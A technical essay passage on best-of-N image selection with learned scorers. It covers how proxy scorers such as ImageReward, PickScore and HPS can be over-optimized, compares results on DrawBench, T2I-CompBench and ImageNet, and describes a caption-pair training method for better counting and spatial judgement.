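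The standard accuracy test wouldn't reveal scorer A's problem either. Scorer A correctly ranks 94% of randomly drawn pairs of different outputs from this generator, compared with 62% to 68% for the preference scorers on ImageReward's test set. Its errors involve d and e, which rarely appear in random pairs but almost always in large pools.

Khalaf and colleagues describe the general pattern. Let q(u) be the average true quality of images at score percentile u. The expected quality of the selected image is then

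Q(N) = ∫₀¹ q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du

As N grows, the weight moves towards u = 1, and the shape of q determines what happens to quality:

- If q rises all the way, larger pools keep helping.
- If q rises and then falls near the top, quality can improve and then decline, which Khalaf and colleagues call reward hacking.
- If q falls and then rises, quality can decline before it improves.
- If q falls all the way, any selection does harm.

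Selected quality can change direction more than once as N grows, contrary to Khalaf and colleagues' claim that it does so at most once for any bounded q. Suppose q is 1 between the 90th and 99th percentiles and in the top 0.01%, and 0 everywhere else. Selected quality then rises to about 0.7 at N = 25, falls below 0.1 at N = 500 and approaches 1 at N = 100,000. The claim holds when q itself changes direction at most once.

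### Measured declines in language models

The experiments on this decline come from language models. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as the "gold" standard in place of human judges, and had it label 100,000 comparisons between texts. They trained smaller scorers on those labels and used them for best-of-N selection. As N grew, the gold score of the selected texts first rose and then fell. It closely followed the formula

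gold score = d · (α − β · d)

where d is the square root of the divergence, and α and β are constants fitted for each scorer. The gold score starts at zero, peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes most of the decline to outputs unlike those the scorer was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a scorer may learn to reward length without limit. An image scorer could likewise over-reward sharpness if sharper pictures usually won in its training data and over-sharpened ones seldom appeared there. Larger scorers had a smaller β, so quality fell less steeply. A larger generator gained less from selection and peaked at almost the same divergence, which suggests that improving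 the generator doesn't by itself correct the scorer's errors.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derive a guarantee that applies to any scorer. Let ε be the scorer's root-mean-square error on ordinary outputs, with quality measured from 0 to 1. Apart from constant factors, the expected shortfall from a chosen standard of good output is at most

C · log(1/ε) / N + √N · ε

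The first term shrinks as the pool grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good output. C measures how rarely the generator produces outputs that meet the chosen standard. If the standard is a correct image, and 5% of images are correct, C is 1/0.05, or 20. The second term grows with the pool, because selection can make an output up to N times as likely. It can therefore multiply the average squared error by at most N, and the root-mean-square error by at most √N.

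Scorer A in Wahi's example has an ε of 0.13. At N = 64, the second term, √N · ε, is about 1, which is the whole range of quality, so the guarantee is useless even though the scorer is fairly accurate on ordinary outputs. Many scorers will do better than this worst case, but Huang and colleagues show that a shortfall close to √N · ε does occur for some combinations of generator and scorer, so no better general guarantee is possible. In their test on school mathematics problems, a language model's accuracy also rose with N at first and then fell.

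The amount of training data limits the benefit too. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model outputs as independent draws from a normal distribution of quality with standard deviation σ. They prove that the average gain cannot exceed

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2rM)))

where K is the divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data and r is the fraction of possible outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, a larger pool no longer raises the limit. Data helps slowly: if r = 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit by only 16%. Their tests with language models, in which a 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled the data, fitted this kind of growth closely.

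These experiments show that a decline can happen and that better scorers make it milder. They don't show at what N it would begin for images, which depends on how often the generator produces pictures that the scorer overrates.

### Images that are either right or wrong

Some prompts, such as "four red cups left of a plate", allow a simpler measure of quality because each image is either correct or incorrect. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, show that the accuracy of best-of-N then depends only on the share π of the generator's images that are correct and the scorer's ROC curve.

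To draw an ROC curve, set a threshold on the score and count the images above it. The true-positive rate T is the share of correct images above the threshold, and the false-positive rate f is the share of incorrect ones. As the threshold drops from the highest score to the lowest, both rates rise from 0 to 1, and the curve plots T against f. The accuracy of best-of-N is

1 − N · (1 − π) · ∫₀¹ ψ(f)^(N−1) df, with ψ(f) = (1 − π)(1 − f) + π(1 − T(f))

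Here ψ(f) is the probability that a random candidate scores below the threshold. The expression subtracted from 1 is the probability that an incorrect image wins. Any of the N candidates can win this way if it is incorrect (probability 1 − π) and outscores the other N − 1.

With two candidates, the gain in accuracy reduces to

π · (1 − π) · (2 · AUC − 1)

AUC is the area under the ROC curve, which equals the probability that a random correct image outscores a random incorrect one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and no gain. As N becomes very large, only the start of the curve matters. If the curve leaves the origin with slope k, accuracy approaches

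k · π / (k · π + 1 − π)

The slope k is how many times more often a correct image gets one of the very highest scores than an incorrect image does.

Two hypothetical scorers show how much this matters. The confirming scorer ranks half of the correct images first and the other half randomly among the incorrect ones. The rejecting scorer ranks half of the incorrect images last and the other half randomly among the correct ones. Both have an AUC of 0.75. Suppose 30% of the generator's images are correct.

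| N | Accuracy with the confirming scorer | Accuracy with the rejecting scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 40.5% | 40.5% |
| 4 | 57% | 45% |
| 16 | 94% | 46% |
| Very large | 100% | 46% |

As the pool of candidates grows, a scorer that only notices gross failures, such as a missing plate, soon stops helping, while one that reliably identifies even some correct images continues to improve the result. A test with two candidates per prompt would rate these scorers as equal. Dorner and colleagues prove that results from small pools can't, in general, predict results from large ones. They saw this with language models on a school mathematics question, where several scorers gave nearly the same accuracy up to N = 3 and then diverged.

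They also prove that accuracy never falls as N grows if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases from left to right. The curve is concave when a higher score always means a higher chance of being correct, which is the same as q rising throughout its range in the formula for Q(N). Scorers A and B in Wahi's example both violate this condition.

These results apply to one prompt at a time. A scorer can have a high AUC over a mixed set of prompts only because it gives low scores to images for hard prompts, and those images are more often wrong. That doesn't help it choose among candidates for the same prompt.

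Pass-or-fail scorers have a similar ceiling. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), a scorer accepts or rejects each candidate, and the system picks one of the accepted candidates at random. Suppose that 5% of images are correct, and that the scorer accepts 90% of the correct ones and 5% of the incorrect ones. For every 1,000 images, it accepts about 45 correct and 47 incorrect ones, so accuracy can't exceed 49%. With ten candidates, the system delivers a correct image 30% of the time, compared with 40% for a perfect scorer, which would find a correct image whenever there is one. With 100 candidates, the system reaches 49% and the perfect scorer 99%. The scorer's mistakes are harder to see in small pools because those pools often contain no correct image, so even a perfect scorer would often fail.

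### What selection cannot change

A scorer can't shift a feature that is the same in every candidate, so a preference for warm light has no effect if all 16 images show cups in equally warm light. The shift of 0.53 in the first worked example is measured in standard deviations of warmth among the generator's images, so the visible change is small when those images are all nearly equally warm. The same scorer can therefore produce an obvious bias with one generator and almost none with another whose images vary less, and the bias can also differ from prompt to prompt.

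Best-of-N selection limits how common a rare feature can become, because every selected image comes from the unmodified generator. Training the generator against the same scorer has no such limit. If a fraction z of the generator's images have some feature, the selected image has it with probability at most 1 − (1 − z)^N, even when the scorer prefers that feature to everything else. For example, a strange texture that appears in one image per thousand can appear in at most 1.6% of selected images at N = 16.

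## What changes when only the scorer is changed

If selection shifts every feature that correlates with the score, two scorers that disagree should pick different images from the same pool. Researchers test this by changing the scorer while keeping the generator, prompts and number of candidates fixed. The two fullest comparisons are by Ma and colleagues, using FLUX.1-dev, and by Riise and colleagues, using the autoregressive model Infinity. Their main results come from plain best-of-N.

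### Loss of variety on ImageNet

Ma and colleagues began with a simpler task than text-to-image generation. ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into classes such as "golden retriever", and their generator, SiT-XL, takes a class label in place of a prompt. They judged sets of 50,000 generated images with two standard measures, both based on an older image classifier called Inception. The first is the Inception Score:

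IS = exp(average over images of KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y)))

Here p(y|x) is the classifier's probabilities for image x, p(y) is the average of those probabilities over the whole set, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The score is high when the classifier gives each image a high probability for one class and the set covers many classes. Variety within a class doesn't raise the score, so 50 nearly identical retrievers score as well as 50 different ones.

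The second measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares the generated images with real photographs:

FID = ‖μ − μ_r‖² + tr(Σ + Σ_r − 2(ΣΣ_r)^½)

In this formula, μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of Inception's internal features for the generated images, and μ_r and Σ_r are those for real photographs. A lower FID is better. The covariance measures how spread out the images are, so FID gets worse when they become too similar.

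The scorers in this experiment were two other classifiers, one based on CLIP and one on DINO, an image network trained without labels. Each selected the candidate it rated highest for the requested class. As the candidate pools grew, the Inception Score kept rising, but FID began to worsen beyond a certain pool size.

To find out why, Ma and colleagues measured precision, roughly the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall, the share of real images that resemble some generated one. Precision rose and recall fell, so the individual images were getting better while the set covered less of the variety in real photographs. Both classifiers score each image alone, so an image doesn't score higher for differing from those already selected. If a classifier gives its highest scores to retrievers that face the camera, most of the selected retrievers will face the camera.

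Ma and colleagues named this "verifier hacking", after reward hacking in reinforcement learning. It differs from the declines measured in language models, where the individual outputs got worse. Here the images became less varied, which doesn't matter to someone who wants one picture of a retriever but does to someone who wants 50 different ones.

A scorer that evaluates the whole set can avoid the problem. In another run, the program started with 1,024 random images and repeatedly added the candidates that gave the set the lowest FID. FID then improved steadily. This method selects images using the same metric as the final test, and Ma and colleagues offer it only as a proof of concept.

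### Four scorers on DrawBench

Ma and colleagues used FLUX.1-dev to generate images for the 200 DrawBench text prompts, with a search budget of 2,880 function evaluations (NFE), or 96 candidates, per prompt. They selected images separately with the LAION aesthetic predictor, CLIPScore, ImageReward and an ensemble of all three. The ensemble ranks the candidates by each scorer, averages the three ranks and keeps the image with the lowest average. An image ranked 1st, 60th and 50th has an average rank of 37, so it loses to an image ranked 10th by all three. Because the ensemble uses ranks, the scores don't need to be on a common scale.

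| Images selected with | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Ensemble | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Selecting by a scorer is bound to raise that scorer's own score, so the other columns are more informative. Selecting by aesthetic score lowered CLIPScore, and vice versa. Ma and colleagues suggest that the aesthetic predictor often favours highly stylised images that depart from the prompt, while CLIP favours images that match the prompt even if they look worse. Selecting by ImageReward raised every column, but the aesthetic score only slightly. For the ensemble, Gemini's grade is the only independent result, because the ensemble selected for the other three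 scores.

Selecting for CLIPScore among 96 candidates raised it by just 0.11, while selecting for aesthetic score lowered it by 0.02, nearly a fifth of that gain. Ma and colleagues describe the loss from selecting with the wrong scorer as only about 2%, which makes it sound smaller than it is.

Such fractions also show how closely two scorers agree. If their scores are jointly normal, the gain in score B from selecting with A, divided by the gain from selecting with B itself, equals the correlation between A and B among candidates for one prompt. The answer should be the same in both directions, and in this table it roughly is:

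- The aesthetic predictor and CLIPScore have a correlation of about −0.2 in both directions.
- The aesthetic predictor and ImageReward have a correlation of about 0.03 in both directions.
- CLIPScore and ImageReward have a correlation of about 0.3 in one direction and 0.4 in the other, and rounding in the published scores could explain most of that difference.

By ImageReward's standard, then, choosing with the aesthetic predictor was little better than choosing at random.

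Gemini's grade rose under all four scorers. Selecting with the aesthetic predictor, the weakest by this measure, raised it by 1.75 points, and switching to the ensemble raised it by another 2.14. On these prompts, the choice of scorer mattered about as much as whether to select at all. This ranking of scorers depends on an automatic judge, and *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) found that different kinds of automatic judges err in opposite directions when they compare selection with reinforcement learning.

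### Why the ranking changes on T2I-CompBench

Ma and colleagues then repeated the comparison with the same generator on 1,800 prompts from T2I-CompBench, which mostly measures accuracy rather than visual appeal. The budget of 1,920 NFE allowed 64 candidates.

| Images selected with | Colour | Shape | Texture | Spatial | Number | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.769 | 0.519 | 0.629 | 0.243 | 0.617 | 0.360 |
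| Aesthetic predictor | 0.762 | 0.512 | 0.583 | 0.259 | 0.616 | 0.347 |
| CLIPScore | 0.801 | 0.572 | 0.701 | 0.299 | 0.646 | 0.370 |
| ImageReward | 0.830 | 0.627 | 0.736 | 0.315 | 0.679 | 0.381 |
| Ensemble | 0.820 | 0.596 | 0.720 | 0.304 | 0.662 | 0.375 |

The ensemble came first on DrawBench, but here ImageReward beats it in all six groups. In five of the six, choosing from 64 images by aesthetic score gives worse results than taking the first image, most clearly on texture.

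The two benchmarks measure different things. Gemini's grade on DrawBench averages five aspects: accuracy, originality, visual quality, internal consistency and emotional resonance. In a run with the ensemble and 64 search iterations, accuracy rose by 4.5 points, originality by 7.8 and emotional resonance by 5.4, while visual quality and consistency barely changed. Nearly three quarters of the gain therefore came from originality and emotional resonance, which T2I-CompBench doesn't measure. The aesthetic predictor has a third of the votes in the ensemble. Those votes probably help with a grade that includes originality and emotion, but on T2I-CompBench they make the ensemble less likely to choose the correct image.

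Part of ImageReward's lead may come from how the images were evaluated. T2I-CompBench checks colours, shapes and textures with a version of BLIP, the network ImageReward is built on, so the benchmark and ImageReward may make some of the same mistakes. This can't explain the whole lead, because ImageReward also led on positions and numbers, which the benchmark checks with an unrelated object detector.

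A scorer that does well on one task can also be nearly useless on another. On ImageNet, Ma and colleagues tried a scorer that uses neither the class label nor a prompt. It compares the final image with the generator's prediction of that image shortly before the end, and gives higher scores to candidates that change little. These scores closely tracked the classifiers' ratings and worked well for selection. On DrawBench, with the CLIP version of the same scorer, CLIPScore stayed at 0.71 after 16 search iterations and ImageReward rose only from 0.97 to 1.04. A small change near the end may indicate a clean image, but it is weak evidence that the image matches the prompt.

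### The same comparison on an autoregressive model

Riise and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Infinity-2B, a smaller model than FLUX.1-dev (2 billion parameters versus 12 billion). They added a fifth scorer, LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. The table shows their best-of-195 results on T2I-CompBench++ for each scorer.

| Prompt group | No selection | Aesthetic predictor | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Ensemble | LLaVA-OneVision |
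|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Shape | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Texture | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Spatial | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Number | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Complex | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

Several results match those from FLUX.1-dev, even though the generator is very different. Selecting images by aesthetic score again lowers texture accuracy, and selecting by ImageReward again gives the best results for colour, shape and texture.

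In the spatial row, however, ImageReward raised accuracy only from 0.26 to 0.27 when selecting from 195 images, while LLaVA-OneVision reached 0.36 with pools of the same size. The generator was clearly producing better layouts that ImageReward failed to select. On FLUX.1-dev, ImageReward improved the spatial score from 0.243 to 0.315 with only 64 candidates, so a scorer's usefulness for a given task can also depend on the generator.

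LLaVA-OneVision rated candidates only as pass or fail, so several could tie. In another run, Riise and colleagues used ImageReward to break the ties. The combination scored 0.35 on spatial prompts and 0.64 on number prompts. It matched or beat ImageReward alone in every group except shape, where it scored 0.01 lower.

One of their examples shows the trade-off with 390 candidate images for the prompt "a metallic ring and a fluffy hat". The aesthetic predictor chose an attractive image with no metallic ring. The other scorers chose images that included the ring but had badly drawn hands.

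### Scores in larger pools

Riise and colleagues also measured how fast the best score rises with the size of the pool. They generated 500 images for each DrawBench prompt, drew random subsets of k images, recorded the highest score in each subset and repeated this ten times. For the aesthetic predictor, CLIPScore and ImageReward alike, the average highest score closely followed

best score ≈ α · log(k) + β

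where α and β are constants for each scorer. Each doubling of the pool therefore adds about the same amount, and going from 250 to 500 images gains no more than going from two to four.

The gains in their separate best-of-N results slow down even more. With ImageReward as the scorer, the score rose from 0.94 without selection to 1.41 with 54 candidates, and then only to 1.52 with 390. The gain per doubling of candidates fell from about 0.08 to 0.04. Such a curve shows only how the scorer's own score changes. The aesthetic predictor and CLIPScore both produce a smooth rise, although they favour different images.

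On average, the side effects also grow slowly as the number of candidates increases. Aesthetic selection from 54 candidates raised Infinity's aesthetic score from 6.06 to 6.92 and lowered its CLIPScore from 0.71 to 0.68. With 390 candidates, the scores were 7.19 and 0.67, so most of the drop in CLIPScore had occurred by 54 candidates.

Small differences between these results may be due to chance. With the ensemble, the ImageReward score was 1.21 for 54 candidates, 1.16 for 195 and 1.28 for 390. A larger pool shouldn't lower a score that the ensemble uses, so gaps of about 0.05 on 200 prompts are weak evidence of a real difference. The change from 0.97 to 0.99 under aesthetic selection on FLUX.1-dev may also be due to chance.

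### Comparisons judged by people

In an earlier experiment, Xu and colleagues selected from pools of 64 Stable Diffusion 1.4 images with three preference scorers: ImageReward (their own), PickScore, and HPS, the predecessor of HPSv2. People then compared the selected images with unselected ones. On prompts from real users, they preferred the selected image 67.2% of the time for HPS, 72.2% for PickScore and 73.3% for ImageReward. The order was the same on a second set of prompts, with rates from 69.2% to 74.4%.

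The same images show that using a scorer to judge its own selections is misleading. Selecting with ImageReward raised the ImageReward score by 1.23, about twice the 0.60 gained by selecting with PickScore, but the human win rates differed by about one percentage point. Xu and colleagues also trained the generator on each of the three scorers. The scorers ranked in the same order, with lower win rates of 53% to 58%.

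Ma, Shui and colleagues swapped scorers in a more aggressive procedure. The scorer first picks whichever of four generators produces images with the highest average score for the prompt. That generator makes a batch of images, and the scorer keeps the highest-scoring one. The program then adds some noise to that image, generates a new batch from it and repeats this for four rounds. With PickScore as the scorer, the example images were oversaturated and inconsistent with their prompts, while ImageReward and HPSv2 gave unstable results. In a test on 100 pairs, people preferred the results from HPSv3 to those from ImageReward 87% of the time.

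That gap is much wider than those in the best-of-64 experiment, but it doesn't measure the effect of best-of-N selection alone. The scorers may have picked different generators, and each round started from the previous winner, so a scorer's preferences could build up over the rounds. The oversaturation is better evidence of the direction of PickScore's bias than of its size in an ordinary best-of-N pool.

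### Agreement between preference scorers

ImageReward, PickScore and the HPS models all aim to predict human preference, so a gain under one might also appear under the others. Kim and Mills (2026), in *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation*, counted how often this happens. They trained small networks to predict an image's HPSv2 score from the prompt and the starting noise, before the image is generated. For each of 100 prompts, the network predicted scores for 100 noise arrays, and the generator SDXL made an image only from the array with the highest prediction. They then compared that image with an unselected one under four scorers.

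With Kim and Mills's best predictor, the chosen image scored higher under HPSv2 on 58 of 100 prompts. Of those 58, it also scored higher under HPSv3 on 43, under PickScore on 41 and under ImageReward on only 30. It scored higher under all four on 16 prompts. About nine would be expected if the four results were independent, so the scorers' criteria overlap to some extent. Across all the predictors tested this way, including ones trained on PickScore, the number of prompts with a higher score under all four ranged from 12 to 17.

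These counts probably understate how well a gain transfers under ordinary best-of-N. The predictors were weak. On a larger set of prompts, the best one raised SDXL's average HPSv2 score only from 0.2869 to 0.2888, so many of the comparisons were close to comparisons between two random images. Selecting with the real scorer would produce larger gains, which should transfer more often. The counts still indicate how often these scorers disagree about two images from the same generator.

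ImageReward differed from the others in rating the chosen image higher on only 43 of the 100 prompts, though with so few prompts that isn't clearly different from half. For "Four dogs on the street", two of the predictors led to images with four dogs, but ImageReward ranked one of these last. PickScore gave its highest score to an image with three dogs.

Average scores can hide such disagreements. A predictor trained on PickScore improved the ImageReward score on only 46 of the 100 prompts, but it raised the average from 0.58 to 0.64 because a few large gains outweighed many small losses.

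### Search near a starting point

Ma and colleagues partly blamed verifier hacking on random search itself, because it draws from the whole space of starting noise and so quickly finds images that suit the scorer's bias. They proposed two algorithms that make smaller changes. Zero-order search works as follows:

1. Draw a random noise array, called the pivot.
2. Make several variations of it, all at the same fixed distance from the pivot.
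3. Generate an image from each variation and score it.
4. Make the best variation the new pivot, and repeat from step 2.

Search over paths makes its changes partway through generation:

1. Start several images from random noise and stop each at an intermediate noise level.
2. Make several copies of each unfinished image and add different fresh noise to each copy.
3. Remove somewhat more noise than was added, and score the results.
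4. Keep the best few, and repeat from step 2 until the images are finished.
5. Deliver the finished image with the highest score.

The scorers in step 3 expect finished pictures, so the program first has the generator predict what each unfinished image will look like.

Both methods move towards the images the scorer rates highest more slowly than random search does. Ninety-six independent draws can land anywhere in the generator's range, and the best of them is likely to score far above average. A zero-order search with the same budget and two variations per round makes 48 short moves, each to an image similar to the last, so its result still depends heavily on the first random draw. On ImageNet, these short moves also preserve variety, because thousands of separate searches start from different images and stay close to them. When Ma and colleagues increased the distance between the pivot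 and its variations, FID began to worsen again once the search had used more than about 1,000 NFE.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search*, classify zero-order search as local search and search over paths as a mix of local and global search. They note the familiar problem that local methods can get stuck at a local maximum, where every small change lowers the score even though much better images exist elsewhere.

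Slower drift wasn't an advantage on DrawBench. With ImageReward as the scorer, random search reached an ImageReward score of 1.58, compared with 1.50 for zero-order search and 1.49 for search over paths. Gemini's grades, in the same order, were 87.09, 86.22 and 86.33. Random search also had the highest grade with the other three scoring rules, including the aesthetic predictor. Under aesthetic selection, zero-order search lowered CLIPScore to 0.69, the same as random search. The evidence that local search protects against bias therefore comes mainly from the ImageNet results, where selection reduced variety. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models for Infrared Data Generation* (2025) nonetheless presents zero-order search as a way to reduce verifier hacking.

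*Trust-Region Noise Search for Black-Box Alignment of Diffusion and Flow Models* (Schweiger, Cremers and Ram, 2026) describes a method that combines random sampling with local search. The method uses about a fifth of its budget for random draws, then searches around the best few. It widens the search region around each one after successes and narrows it after failures. The paper reports better results than random search for the same computation. Because the method reaches higher scores, it may also exploit a flawed scorer more effectively.

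Beam search on Infinity also outperforms random search. It keeps a few partial images at each of the 13 scales, tries several continuations of each, and retains those that lead to the best finished pictures. With the aesthetic predictor and 390 images, Riise and colleagues raised the aesthetic score to 7.75 with beam search and 7.19 with random search, while CLIPScore ended at 0.67 in both cases. The higher aesthetic score didn't bring a larger side effect, at least as measured by CLIPScore.

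### Selected images and the generator's distribution

Each image selected by best-of-N, considered alone, stays within the generator's learned distribution. This is less certain for methods that alter the noise. When Ma and colleagues tested gradient steps on ImageNet, they rescaled the noise after each step to keep its overall size normal.

The DrawBench results support the argument as far as image quality goes. Even selection with the aesthetic predictor or CLIPScore raised Gemini's grade.

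But selection can make rare images common even when every candidate comes from the generator's distribution. With 96 candidates, a feature found in one image in a hundred can appear in up to 62% of selected images if the scorer strongly prefers it. Selection can also reduce the variety of the set, as the falling recall on ImageNet showed. And the generator's distribution includes its mistakes. The attractive picture without a metallic ring was an ordinary sample from Infinity, and the aesthetic predictor selected it from 390 candidates.

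## Scorers that cannot count or locate objects, and a training method that helps

ImageReward barely improved Infinity's accuracy on spatial prompts, although another scorer found better layouts in pools of the same size. This may be because ImageReward can't tell a correct layout from a wrong one. Su and colleagues tested the common scorers and found that several do little better than guessing on positions and on some tests of composition and counting. They then trained a scorer that does better, mainly by changing its training data.

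### A test in which looks cannot decide

Two images made for the same prompt differ in sharpness, light and style as well as in what they show, so a comparison between them is a poor test of counting. Su and colleagues therefore kept the image x fixed and varied the caption. The scorer rates the image once with a correct caption c_w and once with a wrong caption c_l, and it passes if

r(x, c_w) > r(x, c_l)

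For a photograph of a mug under a table, the captions might be "a mug under a table" and "a mug on a table". Both captions are paired with the same picture, so its beauty can't affect which one scores higher, and random guessing is correct 50% of the time.

Su and colleagues converted existing test sets into this form. Winoground's captions name the same things in different arrangements, and one part of SugarCrepe swaps attributes between objects. WhatsUp tests positions, CV-Bench tests spatial relations and counting, and CountBench tests counting up to ten. The second column below gives accuracy on ImageReward's test set of human choices. All figures are percentages.

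| Scorer | Human choices | Winoground | SugarCrepe swaps | CV-Bench relations | WhatsUp | CV-Bench counts | CountBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.1 | 55.4 | 71.9 | 53.5 | 48.9 | 57.8 | 82.6 |
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 56.8 | 83.9 | 51.8 | 52.0 | 55.6 | 63.4 |
| PickScore | 61.6 | 54.6 | 64.9 | 51.7 | 50.6 | 52.8 | 73.8 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 54.2 | 67.0 | 48.9 | 50.0 | 56.2 | 79.9 |
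| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 66.9 | 72.1 | 79.1 | 85.9 | 62.7 | 87.2 |
| VQAScore | 56.8 | 72.9 | 86.1 | 79.2 | 84.6 | 63.4 | 66.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.6 | 83.4 | 95.7 | 89.2 | 97.0 | 70.5 | 85.9 |

The first four scorers are within four points of chance on both position tests. In counting, they are close to chance on CV-Bench but well above it on CountBench. They recognise objects much better than they locate them. ImageReward, for example, scored the correct caption higher 96.1% of the time when the wrong caption mentioned something that wasn't in the picture.

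*Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness when scorers compared two generated images for one prompt, a setup closer to best-of-N. GPT-5 wrote prompts with several spatial relations, then changed one to three relations in each. Image generators produced an image for each version, and people checked the resulting 365 pairs. Given the original prompt, ImageReward scored the correct image higher in 47.9% of pairs, PickScore in 50.9% and HPSv2.1 in 46.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly in 95.1%, so the images contained the necessary information.

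### What a weak counter does with "four stop signs"

*ReNO* reports that the fast generator SD-Turbo gets 38% of GenEval's counting prompts right without selection. Suppose a user asks for "a photo of four stop signs" and 38% of the generator's images show exactly four. A pool of 50 would contain about 19 correct images, but if the scores were unrelated to the number of signs, the selected image would still be correct only 38% of the time.

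PickScore's 52.8% on CV-Bench counts is slightly better than that. The table compares it with a scorer at 71.7%, which Su and colleagues' final scorer reached on the same test. The calculation assumes that the scores of correct and incorrect images are normally distributed with equal spread, and that the test accuracy equals the probability that a correct image outscores an incorrect one.

| N | Correct picks, scorer at 52.8% | Correct picks, scorer at 71.7% | Perfect picker |
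|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| 2 | 39% | 48% | 62% |
| 10 | 42% | 68% | 99% |
| 50 | 43% | 80% | 100% |

With the weak counter, 49 extra images raise accuracy by only five points, because the choice of image depends mostly on features other than the count. If crowded pictures score higher, accuracy can fall below 38%.

Su and colleagues' results for this prompt come from a training experiment, not from best-of-N selection. They trained a generator using each of several scorers, and only the version trained with their own scorer drew four signs, though with some distortions.

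### The loss of visual skills in preference training

HPSv3 beats the older scorers on positions, but it does worse than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the vision-language model (VLM) in the last row of the first table. HPSv3's accuracy is 66.9% on Winoground and 85.9% on WhatsUp, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B's is 83.4% and 97.0%. HPSv3 predicts human choices about ten points better, though. Su and colleagues treat this as a comparison before and after preference training.

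The comparison is inexact because Ma, Shui and colleagues built HPSv3 on Qwen2-VL-7B, an earlier model than Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In the test by Tang and colleagues, HPSv3 even scored higher than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 65.2% to 60.2%, a lead of only about 18 pairs.

Su and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison, training a smaller model, Qwen3-2B, on ImageReward's pairs alone. Its accuracy on human choices rose from 55.3% to 66.3%, while its average over the eight visual tests fell from 85.4% to 78.4%. Its WhatsUp score fell from 91.2% to 73.2%. An unrelated model, SmolVLM2, lost 6.7 points on the visual average after the same training. These two results are stronger evidence of erosion than the HPSv3 comparison.

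Their explanation is that the two images in a preference pair differ in both looks and correctness. If sharper pictures usually win, a scorer can predict most choices by rewarding sharpness, without counting objects. More data of the same kind won't remove this shortcut. HPSv3 had about eleven times as many training pairs as ImageReward.

Preference data contain information about correctness. *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (2025) reports examples in which both images were high quality and annotators consistently favoured the one that followed the prompt more closely. But a scorer can often predict the annotators' choice without using that information.

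### Three repairs that fell short

Su and colleagues first tried to keep the VLM's skills by changing how they trained it. All three attempts used Qwen3-2B and ImageReward's pairs.

Standard fine-tuning updated the last nine layers of the language model. Gentler versions updated only the last four, or used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. The gentler versions kept slightly more visual skill but predicted human choices less well, and none came close to the original model's visual accuracy. Stopping training sooner wouldn't have helped, because early checkpoints did worse on the visual tests than later ones.

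**Weight merging.** Here they averaged the original and fine-tuned weights:

merged weights = (1 − λ) · original + λ · fine-tuned

The hope was that some λ between 0 and 1 would combine the strengths of both models. But accuracy on human choices was highest at λ = 1, which is the fine-tuned model itself. Visual accuracy at intermediate values fell below a straight line between the two endpoints, and small amounts of merging were especially harmful.

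**Calibrating the "yes" probability.** This version still uses the model's probability of answering "Yes" as the score and trains the model to fit that probability to human choices, while the other versions add a new output layer to produce the score. It preserved most of the visual skill, but its accuracy on human choices was about two points lower than with the new layer.

Part of that shortfall may come from the formula. Two probabilities can differ by at most 1, so the Bradley–Terry model's confidence in a choice can never exceed σ(1), or about 73%. Su and colleagues rejected the method because they wanted a scorer good at both tasks, but someone who mainly wants the right number of objects might still accept the two-point loss.

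### Training on one image with two captions

Their solution, CrossPairs, uses the fixed-image test as training data. To see why this removes the shortcut, split the score into two parts:

r(x, c) = a(x) + m(x, c)

Here a(x) is the image's average score over all prompts, which captures looks and anything else that doesn't depend on the prompt. The remainder, m(x, c), depends on how the image and prompt go together. For an ordinary preference pair, the difference in scores is

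r(x_w, c) − r(x_l, c) = [a(x_w) − a(x_l)] + [m(x_w, c) − m(x_l, c)]

Training can increase this difference through either bracket, so it may improve the scorer's sense of looks and leave m unchanged. In a CrossPair, both captions belong to the same image, and a(x) cancels:

r(x, c_w) − r(x, c_l) = m(x, c_w) − m(x, c_l)

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on this difference, so adding any function of the image alone to the score would leave the loss unchanged. The scorer can therefore lower the loss only by changing how it matches images to captions.

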